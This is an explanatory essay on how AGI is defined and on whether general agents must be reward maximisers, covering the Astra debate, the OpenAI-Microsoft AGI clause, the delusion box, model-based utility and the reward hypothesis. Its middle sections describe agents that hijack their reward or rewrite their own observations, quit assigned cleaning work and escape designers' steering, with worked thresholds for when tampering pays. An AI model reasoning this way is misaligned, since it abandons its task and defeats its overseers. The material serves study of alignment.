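Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected to how Astra had learned. He said a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet or use vast computing power for the simplest query. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. As a definition, this would exclude every human. A weaker version, requiring a machine to learn from about as much material as people do, would still exclude Astra if its training counts.

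Agüera y Arcas thought AGI had arrived with the first language models, so he did not think Astra had crossed a threshold. He and Bach could agree about everything Astra does and how OpenAI trained it, and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

Investors had another standard. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first day of trading after Huang's post, while shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things to be a useful signal, and suggested looking at real interest rates instead. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth should raise real rates by about one point, but Astra barely moved them. This suggests that investors did not expect explosive economic growth, but a machine could meet many definitions of AGI without causing it.

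### Whether AGI is already here

The case for calling it AGI does not depend on Astra. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their 2023 claim on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task because mastering it opens the way to other tasks. Language doesn't play this role in people, since brain damage can destroy someone's ability to speak or understand words but leave them able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. He replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

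His argument is persuasive about breadth. A chess program cannot even attempt a legal question, while GPT-4 could attempt almost anything one could put into words. But attempting a task is a low standard. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning and for storing new memories under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, so its breadth had large gaps even compared with what an ordinary person does every day.

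In 2026 Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks went further and claimed in *Nature* that there was clear evidence of human-level intelligence in AI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say this claim relied partly on success in the Turing test, and argue that such claims mistake statistical approximation for intelligence.

The critics are only partly right about the history. They argue that "AGI" originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that others later weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or economic usefulness. Flexibility was central for Goertzel and for Legg and Hutter. But the economic meaning is as old as the term, since Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest known, already depended on whether a system could replace people in industrial and military work.

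Their criticism of benchmarks is better supported. A test isolates a narrow ability under controlled conditions, and developers can train on it or on closely similar data. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting the gullibility of non-expert judges. Medical models have kept answering correctly after researchers removed essential information from the questions, which suggests that they weren't using that information. Small changes to the questions also disrupted their answers.

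Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they have never seen, but this does not show that they can reason abstractly. In one study, people and language models often agreed on how reliable news sources were. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently even if the prompt mentioned the uncertainty.

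Block's table is the extreme case of right answers from the wrong process. In the news study, the researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour, specifically how confident the answers were when the evidence was weak, so the study does not show that behaviour is a poor guide in general. A good test of metacognition would include questions with weak evidence. Differences in process matter in practice because they predict failures elsewhere. If a difference never led to any failure, a definition based on performance could ignore it, though someone who uses "intelligence" to mean a kind of process would still object.

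Their last objection is that current models lack persistent goals of their own and need people to formulate tasks and correct mistakes. Needing supervision counts against a model under the Charter's definition. It is less clear that an AGI must have its own goals, because in Legg and Hutter's definition, which the critics cite as an original standard, the agent's goal comes from outside, through rewards.

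The critics' economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The estimate is a forecast, published in 2025, and low productivity growth may also reflect slow adoption.

### The proposal to drop AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal, partly because the shared word creates an illusion of consensus. Two laboratories may both say they are building AGI when one wants a machine that can replace workers and the other wants a theory of learning, so they never argue about which aim is better. The word also supports bad science, because a vague hypothesis is hard to refute. If a paper reports a high score as progress towards AGI without specifying what result would have counted against that claim, almost any improvement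 will confirm it.

They also criticise attempts at a neutral definition, including universal intelligence, for hiding value judgements about which abilities are worth having. The problem with reference machines supports this criticism, since someone has to choose what counts as simple. They also think money and luck influence research goals too much, as in definitions based on economic value and the pursuit of record benchmark scores. The pursuit of record scores also makes them sceptical of the ARC benchmarks, although these aim to measure something other than memorised skill.

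They use "generality debt" to mean relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. An engineer can test a bridge under its normal load, but a system meant to do anything has no normal conditions to test it under. Finally, they worry about exclusion. Companies promise machines that will serve every community and replace experts in every field, yet few of those communities or experts have any say in the goals, and the cost of computation shuts out most universities.

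They recommend setting specific goals, pursuing many at once, and involving more people in choosing them. ARC Prize reports a similarly specific finding, that Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median player when it could keep its reasoning. A reader can check that claim and see what it leaves out, which isn't possible with "AGI has arrived".

One reply is that a vague concept can still have clear cases. "Bald" has no exact boundary, but some people are clearly bald and others clearly are not. A calculator is not an AGI, and a machine that did everything better than any person, and learned new tasks faster, would be one by nearly every definition. The word is useful for discussing that clear case, for example when planning for a time when machines can do all human work. This is a good answer to the critics, quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who call AGI a meaningless concept.

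Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to using AGI as the single goal of a field, so this argument does not answer them. They accept that some concepts are contested, and regard researchers' disagreement about what privacy and fairness mean as healthy. The clear case is also very different from the systems people argue about, so it gives little guidance on what to build next year or whether Astra qualifies.

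A stronger reply is to improve the definitions, as Morris and colleagues tried to do by separating levels of performance from breadth. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that this could avoid some of the traps. They reject it because people usually want AGI to be a goal that unites the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and because the word now carries so much hype that careful definitions may not help. Their view gained some support in September 2026, when neither Brockman nor Huang used a careful definition, although such definitions had been available for years. This is a reason to distrust the word in announcements, but a weaker reason for researchers to give it up in papers that state their definition.

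### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a large amount of money depended on what "AGI" meant. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition was in OpenAI's Charter, and two companies with opposite interests could have argued indefinitely about whether a system outperformed humans at "most economically valuable work".

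According to documents reported in December 2024, a 2023 agreement said that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The figure made the definition more precise but left room for dispute, because a system can have the ability to earn money that it has not yet earned. The threshold also depended on what OpenAI owed its investors, so a different deal with them would have changed what counted as AGI even if the technology stayed the same.

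Under an agreement between the companies in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft did not say in its announcement what standard the panel would apply. If the panel had confirmed AGI, the revenue share between the companies would have ended, as would Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to offering its models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft would also have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted until 2030. But it had extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI.

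The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition and the procedure were unchanged. Two months later they replaced both with dates. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, its licence lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. The announcement does not confirm this, but it does not mention AGI, and the Stratechery interviewer also assumed that the term was no longer in the agreement. When Brockman told reporters in September that AGI had arrived, no payment or licence in the published terms depended on whether he was right.

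## The argument that reward-maximising agents are a special case

Most definitions of AGI do not specify what the machine is trying to achieve, so reward maximisers could be a special case of AGI, one kind among several. Calling reinforcement learning (RL) a subclass of AGI expresses this idea only if it means that some AGIs are reward maximisers and others are not. It could also mean that every RL agent is an AGI, that RL is one proposed way to build an AGI, or that any AGI could act as a reward maximiser if asked to.

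### RL agents that are not general

If RL agents were literally a subclass of AGIs, every RL agent would have to be an AGI, just as every dog is a mammal. A very small learner refutes this. Suppose a Q-learning program moves around a maze of nine squares, with four possible moves in each square and a reward of 1 for reaching the exit. It keeps a table of 36 estimated returns. At first it moves at random, but when a move leads to the exit, or to a square with a high estimate, it raises its estimate for that move. If the exit is four moves from the start and the discount factor is 0.9, the estimate for the right first move settles at 0.9³, or about 0.73. The program can then take the shortest route every time.

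This program learned by RL and is also a reward maximiser, because it picks the move with the highest expected return. But its table has no row for a chess position or a question in English, and if someone moved the exit, it would have to correct its old estimates before it could find the new one. It is far below human level in both performance and learning. So at most, generally intelligent reward maximisers form a subclass of AGI.

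### RL as a way to build AGI

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, call reinforcement learning (RL) "one proposal for AGI". They want an AGI that can solve any solvable task and that people can steer towards a particular one. Under the proposal, designers construct a reward that expresses their satisfaction, write an algorithm that learns to maximise it, and make sure that doing the task brings more reward than anything else could. If this works, a sufficiently advanced RL agent "could be called an AGI".

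The proposal describes one way to build AGI. It leaves open whether other methods would work, and what an AGI built another way would pursue. A developer could also use RL to train a system and end up with one that does not seek reward.

Very capable reward maximisers may not meet the requirement that people can steer the system. An agent that took control of its own reward could get the maximum without doing the task, and its designers could then no longer direct it. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues write that AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward maximiser, cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks. Read strictly, their definition would not count AIXI as AGI, because AIXI is too good at getting reward. The definition would also exclude a brilliant person who refused to take orders. Someone who sees general intelligence purely as an ability would drop the requirement.

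### Whether any AGI could act as a reward maximiser

Humans are RL agents in the sense that they can take part in RL tasks. Alexander calls this the "synthetic" sense, and imagines a tournament in which human competitors collect rewards on a screen. He considers it fairly uncontroversial that humans are RL agents in this sense, with some idealisation. The same person might play differently next year, so strictly the agent is the person at one moment, imagined as moved to an isolated room to choose actions forever. Newborn babies and unconscious people don't qualify.

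An AGI should be able to enter the tournament too, but little follows from this. Alexander compares it with chess, which an AGI should be able to play because people can. He adds that an AGI need not do well in the tournament unless someone first shows that people would do well, which he does not think is obvious.

Being able to collect reward is also different from wanting it. A competitor may play for prize money or to impress a friend, and stop caring about points when the tournament ends. An AGI that wanted only to learn might play a game until it understood the rules and then lose interest. Both could act as reward maximisers for a while without being reward maximisers in general.

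In the "organic" sense, reality itself is the environment, and people receive physical rewards such as pleasure and pain. If this were literally true, humans, the best-known examples of general intelligence, would all be reward maximisers. But Alexander finds several problems with this view. RL theorists often place the agent's body in the environment, and the body includes the brain, so a human agent would have to be something separate from its own body and brain. The framework also usually has only one agent, so at most one of us could be the agent in our shared reality. It is also unclear whether a person who touches a hot stove receives the punishment at the touch, when the signal reaches the brain, or after the brain has interpreted it.

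The problem of having many agents is fairly easy to fix. Alexander suggests treating the world from each person's point of view as a separate environment. The uncertainty about reward is more serious, because nobody can check whether people maximise a reward without knowing what it is. A parent who runs into a burning house to save a child expects pain and may not live to feel relief. One could reply that staying outside would have felt worse, but if whatever people choose counts as the most rewarding option, the claim that they maximise reward no longer predicts anything. Alexander accepts the organic sense only as an approximation, much as physicists still use Newton's laws although they are not exactly true.

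### The premises of the subclass argument

The argument that some AGIs are reward maximisers and others are not has four premises.

1. General intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
2. Obtaining reward is one such goal.
3. Some possible agent pursues reward competently across these environments.
4. Some other possible agent is generally intelligent but pursues something else.

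If all four are true, some but not all generally intelligent agents are reward maximisers.

The argument uses Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, which refers to a system's goals, unlike definitions based on human-level performance or on learning. Everitt and Hutter (2018) use both kinds of definition in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. They describe an AI as a program that automatically finds ways to achieve goals, but a superhuman AGI as a system that outperforms humans on most cognitive tasks.

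The argument still holds if the definition of AGI leaves out goals. The class of AGIs would then include systems with no goals as well as systems with different goals, so reward maximisers would be a smaller part of it.

Legg and Hutter's formula is harder to reconcile with the argument that reward-maximising agents are a special case, because it counts only reward. To score near the maximum, an agent has to behave much as a reward maximiser would, whatever its motive. The argument therefore works with the informal definition, where any goal counts, but not straightforwardly with the formula.

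An agent can have reward as its goal, but this differs from having the goal that the reward stands for. The designers of a cleaning robot use reward as a stand-in for clean floors. A reward maximiser in the strict sense pursues the reward number itself, so once it finds another way to raise that number, it behaves differently from an agent whose goal is clean floors.

AIXI is the usual example of a competent reward maximiser, but nobody can build it, so the premise that such an agent is "possible" has to mean that it is mathematically definable. Even then, AIXI is not guaranteed to learn to act optimally in every computable environment. If "possible" meant that engineers could build one, the premise would be a forecast. The existence of people shows that general intelligence can exist in the physical world, but people are examples of generally intelligent reward maximisers only if Alexander's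 organic sense is literally true.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter give the closest recent statement of the view that reward-maximising agents are a special case. They call AIXI a description of general intelligence, but point out that it models only agents that "maximize an external reward signal". They replace the return with other utility functions over the agent's history, and prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. If AIXI counts as possible, these agents should too, since the construction changes what an agent values but not how it learns.

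Continuity roughly means that differences in the very distant future can change the utility only slightly. Without it there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can sell a bottle of wine once. Selling it on day n has utility 1 − 1/n, and never selling it has utility 0. Selling a day later is always better, so there is no best day to sell, but an agent that waits forever gets 0.

Another of their examples brings out how utility differs from return. At each step an agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 1 or a risky one with a reward of 2. The risky action has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards count for ½ at the first step, ¼ at the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth

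½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1

and always choosing the risky one is worth

2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔

A reward maximiser therefore prefers safety. In this calculation, an ending has no value of its own and only cuts off later rewards. A designer who uses a general utility function has to decide what a history that stops is worth. Suppose stopping added 1 to the utility. Since the risky policy is certain to end eventually, it would be worth 1⅔, and the agent would prefer it.

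Everitt and Hutter had already described the relationship between reward and utility in a similar way. They represent many agents as optimising a utility function over the whole history, and note that for RL agents this function is usually the discounted sum of rewards. This makes reward maximisers a special case among agents, but it does not determine which agents are generally intelligent.

Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that some AI safety researchers are trying to develop AGI agents without the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals amount to maximising expected total reward. His own thesis assumes the hypothesis. Majeed's remark is weaker support than Wyeth and Hutter's construction, because these researchers may not succeed. But that construction would also be much weaker support if one could rewrite every utility function as a reward,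 as defenders of the reward hypothesis maintain.

### Four agents and the delusion box

Agents with different goals can have the same beliefs and plan in the same way. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, illustrated this in 2011 with four agents modelled on AIXI. Each one chooses the action with the highest expected sum of

(weight of a future step) × (utility of the history up to that step)

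The agents differ only in their utilities and in how they weight future steps. Ring and Orseau asked how each agent would behave if it could deceive itself.

Ring and Orseau imagined a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Each action has two parts: an instruction to the outside world and a program for the box. Observations from the world pass through the program before they reach the agent. At first the program leaves them unchanged, but the agent can make it output anything. They think a real agent may well find such a shortcut, for example by reprogramming the hardware that issues its rewards.

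| Agent | Utility at each step | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | the reward received | yes |
| Goal seeker | 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, otherwise 0 | yes |
| Prediction seeker | 1 if it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | yes |
| Knowledge seeker | higher the more possible environments its history has ruled out | not consistently |

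A cleaning robot might get an average reward of 0.6 per step for cleaning. It could get 1.0 per step by programming the box that reports its reward to always show full reward. Over ten steps, that gives it 10 instead of an average of 6, so a reward maximiser that knows about the box stops cleaning.

A robot that isn't sure the box exists has to weigh the risk. If P is its probability that there is a box and r is the average reward for honest work, Ring and Orseau calculate that a reward maximiser will use the box at the latest when

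P > 1 / (2 − r)

For r = 0.6, the threshold is about 71%. This figure uses the assumptions least favourable to the box: if there is no box, trying to use it earns nothing and honest work earns the full 1.0. If honest work earned 0.6 either way, the threshold would fall to 60%.

It would be lower still if the robot could try the box for one step and then go back to work. With ten steps left, a successful trial leads to a total of 10. A failed one costs a step and leaves 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Honest work throughout brings 6, so the trial is worthwhile if

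10P + 5.4(1 − P) > 6

which holds when P is above about 13%. A fairly small suspicion is enough when testing it is cheap.

The goal seeker uses the box because its utility depends only on what it observes. In Ring and Orseau's set-up, the value of reaching the goal halves with each step. If reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps, and three false observations would look like success, the box is worth trying as soon as P exceeds 2³/2¹⁰, or 1/128. The prediction seeker can make the box show the same picture forever and predict it perfectly. Both agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world, whereas the reward maximiser only has to replace its reward and can still see the world.

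A knowledge seeker gains nothing from a picture it has chosen itself. Its utility is minus the total prior weight of the environments still consistent with its history. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses, that a cupboard is empty and that it is full. If it does nothing, both survive and its utility is −1. If it opens the cupboard, it rules out one of them and its utility rises to −0.5. If the box generates its view of the cupboard instead, both hypotheses survive and its utility stays at −1.

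Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments rather than full proofs. The knowledge-seeking result strictly covers only an agent that already knows the true environment, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited to be an AGI.

A knowledge-seeking agent would be a poor servant, however. As a robot, it might empty every cupboard to see what was inside, and would have no reason to put anything back. It might also watch coin tosses forever, because its hypotheses are deterministic programs and each toss rules out those that predicted the other result. But it supports the premise that something other than reward can guide a competent agent, and its utility makes sense in any environment that has something to learn.

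The goal seeker shows that giving up reward does not by itself prevent self-deception. It receives no reward signal and still uses the box.

### Utility based on a model of the world

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed a way to give agents ordinary human purposes without making the box attractive. He starts from how people think about things they cannot see. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he was content because he believed they were resting in the kitchen and fairly happy. If he watched a film that evening, it would give him false observations, but he wouldn't revise his beliefs about the real world.

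Hibbard's agent calculates utility in two steps. It first finds the model of its environment that best explains its history, by choosing the model q with the highest value of

P(history | q) × (prior probability of q)

For instance, a model that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2 gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair-coin model gives it 0.5³ = 0.125, so if both models have the same prior, the agent adopts the first.

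It then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model. If a clean floor is worth 1, a dirty one is worth 0, and nothing else matters, the utility is the model's probability that the floor is clean.

Suppose this probability averages 0.6 while the robot cleans and 0.1 while it uses the box and the dirt builds up.

| | Cleaning | Using the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward received per step | 0.6 | 1.0 |
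| Probability that the floor is clean, in the robot's model | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The reward maximiser compares the numbers in the top row and uses the box, while the robot with a model-based utility function compares those in the bottom row and cleans. Both may understand equally well how the box works and how it would affect the floor.

A utility function over histories is not enough to achieve this. The forum post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* points out that such a function still takes in only what the agent can see, which may differ from what is happening outside. But a full history also contains the agent's own actions. When the robot programs the box to show a clean floor, it has a record of doing so, and its model can attribute the picture to the box. Hibbard therefore insists on defining utility in terms of actions as well as observations, whereas the goal seeker's utility depended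 on observations alone.

The robot might also try to change its utility function to one that is always 1. Hibbard proved that, under some usual assumptions, an agent will not choose to do this, because it judges the change by its present utility function. After the change, the robot would stop cleaning, and a dirty floor has low utility under its present function.

Hibbard showed that his approach avoids self-delusion in two simple examples, but did not prove that it does so for a broad class of agents. The approach also depends on what the designers know about the environment. In chess, they can program the complete model in advance. In the physical world, they know that people, buildings and floors exist, but the agent has to learn the details, so they can only give it descriptions to match against the model it learns. If they know nothing about the environment, they cannot define a model-based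 utility function.

If the description matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching. The description may also match the wrong thing, such as a photograph of a clean floor. An inaccurate model causes problems too, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that such a model would lead any agent into much simpler failures. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hairdryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

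A model-based utility function needs some prior knowledge, so it does not work in every computable environment. In a world containing only a chessboard, the robot would find no floor and have nothing to pursue. The robot could still be an AGI by a definition based on human-level performance, since people also live in a particular kind of world. If an AGI must work in all computable environments, the knowledge seeker is a better example of an agent that pursues something other than reward.

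### Agents that learn what to value

Designers may not know how to describe what they want even in a familiar world. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) replaced AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories, and allowed the agent to be uncertain which utility function was right. Such an agent, called a value learner, assigns a probability to each candidate function, revises the probabilities as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the highest average utility. Hibbard reports that Dewey worried about RL agents changing their environments to obtain reward whether or not they achieved their designers' goals.

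Suppose a robot finds an old rug. It estimates a 70% chance that the owner wants it vacuumed and a 30% chance that the rug is a fragile antique. Vacuuming is worth 1 in the first case and −5 in the second. Leaving the rug alone is worth 0, and asking the owner subtracts 0.1.

| Action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Vacuum at once | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8 |
| Leave the rug alone | 0 |
| Ask, then vacuum only if the owner agrees | 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.6 |

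The robot asks because the answer helps it find out what is valuable. A designer could likewise have it treat rewards as evidence about which utility function is correct. If the robot's rules for interpreting evidence took account of the delusion box, a reward it produced with the box would not count as evidence about the rug. The designers still have to write those rules, and if the rules treated every "yes" as genuine, the robot could use the box to fake the owner's permission.

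## The opposite claim, that every goal is a reward

If some generally intelligent agents pursue something other than reward, then reward maximisers are only one kind of AGI. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, that all our goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. If he is right, we can describe every general intelligence that has a goal as a reward maximiser. AGIs with goals would then be a special case of reward maximisers, rather than the other way round.

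The computer scientist John McCarthy held that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if one accepts both this view and the reward hypothesis, solving the reinforcement learning problem would be enough to build AI. They add in a footnote that solving it may also be necessary, because a system that could achieve every goal would have to maximise expected reward, at least implicitly.

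### Turning a utility function into a reward

The simplest support for the hypothesis is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose an agent has a utility function U over finite histories. After each step, a designer can pay the agent the amount by which U has just changed. Over three steps, the rewards add up to

(U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + (U₃ − U₂) = U₃ − U₀

The intermediate utilities cancel out. U₀ is the utility before the agent has done anything, so it is the same for every policy and does not affect which one is best.

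The cleaning robot's utility is 1 if the kitchen is clean and the robot has never entered the bedroom, and 0 otherwise. The kitchen starts out dirty.

| Step | Action | Utility of the history so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | |
| 1 | drive to the kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | mop the kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | enter the bedroom | 0 | −1 |
| Total | | | 0 |

The total is 0, which is also the final utility. If the robot had stayed in the kitchen at step 3, both would have been 1. The method also works when outcomes are uncertain, because the expected sum of the changes equals the expected change in utility. It works with discounting too. If the discount factor is 0.9, the designer can divide the second reward by 0.9, the third by 0.81, and so on.

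The drawback is that these rewards depend on the whole history. The robot receives a penalty of 1 for entering the bedroom if the kitchen is clean and it has never been in the bedroom before, but no penalty otherwise. Something therefore has to remember what happened and calculate the reward from it. A short record is enough for this robot, but other utility functions may require a much longer one, since they could give every possible history an unrelated score. Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or observer with limited memory may not be able to compute such a reward.

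*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction to split a reward for a whole sequence into a reward for each step. This requires assuming that different partial sequences always have different representations, so that no relevant information is lost.

If rewards may depend on the whole history, the hypothesis is true of every goal that a utility function over finite histories can express. This leaves open whether all goals have such a utility function, and which goals a simpler reward could express.

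### From preferences to rewards

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard answer to the question of which goals have a utility function. They considered an agent that compares lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached, and set out four axioms for its preferences. Bowling and colleagues illustrate some of these axioms with an apple, a banana and a piece of chocolate.

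- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate, it prefers the apple to the chocolate.
- Independence: if it prefers the apple to the banana, it also prefers a coin toss for the apple or the chocolate to a toss for the banana or the chocolate.
- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the other two, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between a banana for certain and a lottery that gives the apple with probability p and otherwise the chocolate.

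Continuity provides a way to measure utility. If the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0, and the agent is indifferent when p is 0.7, then the banana has a utility of 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank every lottery by its expected utility under some utility function.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, as with the fixed points of a temperature scale. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) therefore compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to express.

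Bowling and colleagues apply the axioms to lotteries over finite histories. They define a goal as a preference between such lotteries, and count one policy as better than another if, from some time onwards, the agent always prefers the histories the first policy produces. Given the four axioms, a utility function represents this preference, and its change at each step gives a reward that depends on the history. They then ask when it is enough to use a Markov reward, which in their setting depends only on the latest observation and action.

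This takes a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the history that consists of step t followed by history A. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on step t. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them but cannot reverse it, or create a difference where there was none. If γ(t) is 1, for example, the agent does not care which of two histories step t delays, even if it likes one of them much more.

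It is easy to see why this leads to a Markov reward. Let B be the empty history and give it a utility of 0. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

This is the usual rule for calculating a return, which adds the first step's reward to the discounted value of the rest. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can express preferences if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

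The cleaning robot's utility function fails the fifth axiom. Before the robot has mopped the kitchen, entering the bedroom is no worse than doing nothing, because the utility is 0 either way. After it has mopped, entering the bedroom lowers the utility from 1 to 0. Mopping therefore changes the difference in utility between the two choices from 0 to 1, which is impossible under the axiom for any value of γ.

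### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Suppose a robot moves back and forth between a hall and a kitchen, and chooses one of two cleaning fluids for each room. Its designer wants to compare the fluids, so the robot should use a different one in each room, but it doesn't matter which goes where. Let V(1,2) be the expected return of the policy that uses fluid 1 in the hall and fluid 2 in the kitchen.

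The choice of fluid does not affect where the robot goes next. The expected number of visits to each room, discounted for lateness, is therefore the same for every policy. If these numbers are d₁ for the hall and d₂ for the kitchen, then

V(i,j) = d₁ × R(hall, i) + d₂ × R(kitchen, j)

Adding up the returns of the two mixed policies gives each of the four rewards once, multiplied by the number of visits. So does adding up the returns of the two policies that use only one fluid. Therefore

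V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2)

If both mixed policies are optimal, each has the highest possible return, M, and the left side is 2M. The other two policies cannot have returns above M, so each must have a return of exactly M for the right side to equal 2M. Any Markov reward that makes the mixed policies optimal therefore makes all four policies optimal. Even if the mixed policies need not be optimal, no Markov reward can give both of them higher returns than both of the others, because the left side would then be larger than the right.

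This is the central example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). The paper considers three ways for a designer to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions an agent might go through. For each, it proves that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works. A more familiar task of this kind is for a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

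They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of these sets but not all, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not rare, though a randomly drawn set of policies may not resemble anything a designer would want. Abel and colleagues also found efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

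The example depends on what the robot's state includes. If the state recorded which fluid the robot had used in the hall, a designer could give a reward of 1 for using the other one in the kitchen. Abel and colleagues take the states as given, because a reward that depends on the history becomes very hard to learn as the history gets longer. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom. Under that axiom, an earlier step cannot reverse a preference, but which fluid is better in the kitchen depends on which one the robot used in the hall. Another remedy is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional Markov reward characterises that set.

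A second example in the paper by Abel and colleagues is much less troubling for the hypothesis. The designer accepts only policies that take a certain action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can distinguish these policies from the rest, because they all lead to the same histories. Bowling and colleagues exclude such a preference by assumption, which seems reasonable, since the designer could never observe whether it was satisfied.

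Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This result matters more for a general agent, because a designer who does not know where the agent will operate may be unable to choose the right reward.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, look for these limits in three kinds of task that designers plausibly care about. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to put the best one first, because an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy.

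They begin with agents that have several objectives, each with its own reward. They prove that a single Markov reward can replace these only if the designer's ranking of policies matches the ranking given by some weighted sum of the separate returns. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express the goal of making the lowest return as high as possible. Suppose one policy earns 1 for safety and 0 for speed, another earns 0 and 1, and a third earns ½ for each. Their lowest returns are 0, 0 and ½, so the third policy should rank first. But any weighted sum gives the third policy the average of the other two policies' scores, so it cannot rank above both.

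The same theorem excludes ranking objectives in strict order of priority, and maximising one return as long as another stays above a threshold. Bowling and colleagues attribute the threshold case to a failure of independence. A taxi operator, for example, might want to earn as much as possible while keeping expected energy use within a daily budget.

| Plan | Expected earnings | Expected energy left in the budget |
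|---|---|---|
| City trips | 40 | 1 |
| Airport trips | 100 | −1 |
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 3 |
| Toss a coin: city or depot | 20 | 2 |
| Toss a coin: airport or depot | 50 | 1 |

The operator prefers city trips to airport trips because airport trips exceed the budget. But if a coin toss may keep the taxi in the depot, both gambles stay within the budget, and the operator prefers the one with the airport because it earns more. This reversal violates the independence axiom. A longer memory would not help, because the preference depends on probabilities, not on what has happened.

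The operator's goal is arguably badly specified, since a coin toss should not make an unacceptable plan acceptable. The operator could instead demand that the taxi stay within the budget every day. But this goal violates continuity if even the smallest chance of exceeding the budget is intolerable. Bowling and colleagues note that the mathematician Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 and obtained utilities with more than one dimension. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives axioms for a modern version, in which an agent ranks its objectives in strict order of priority.

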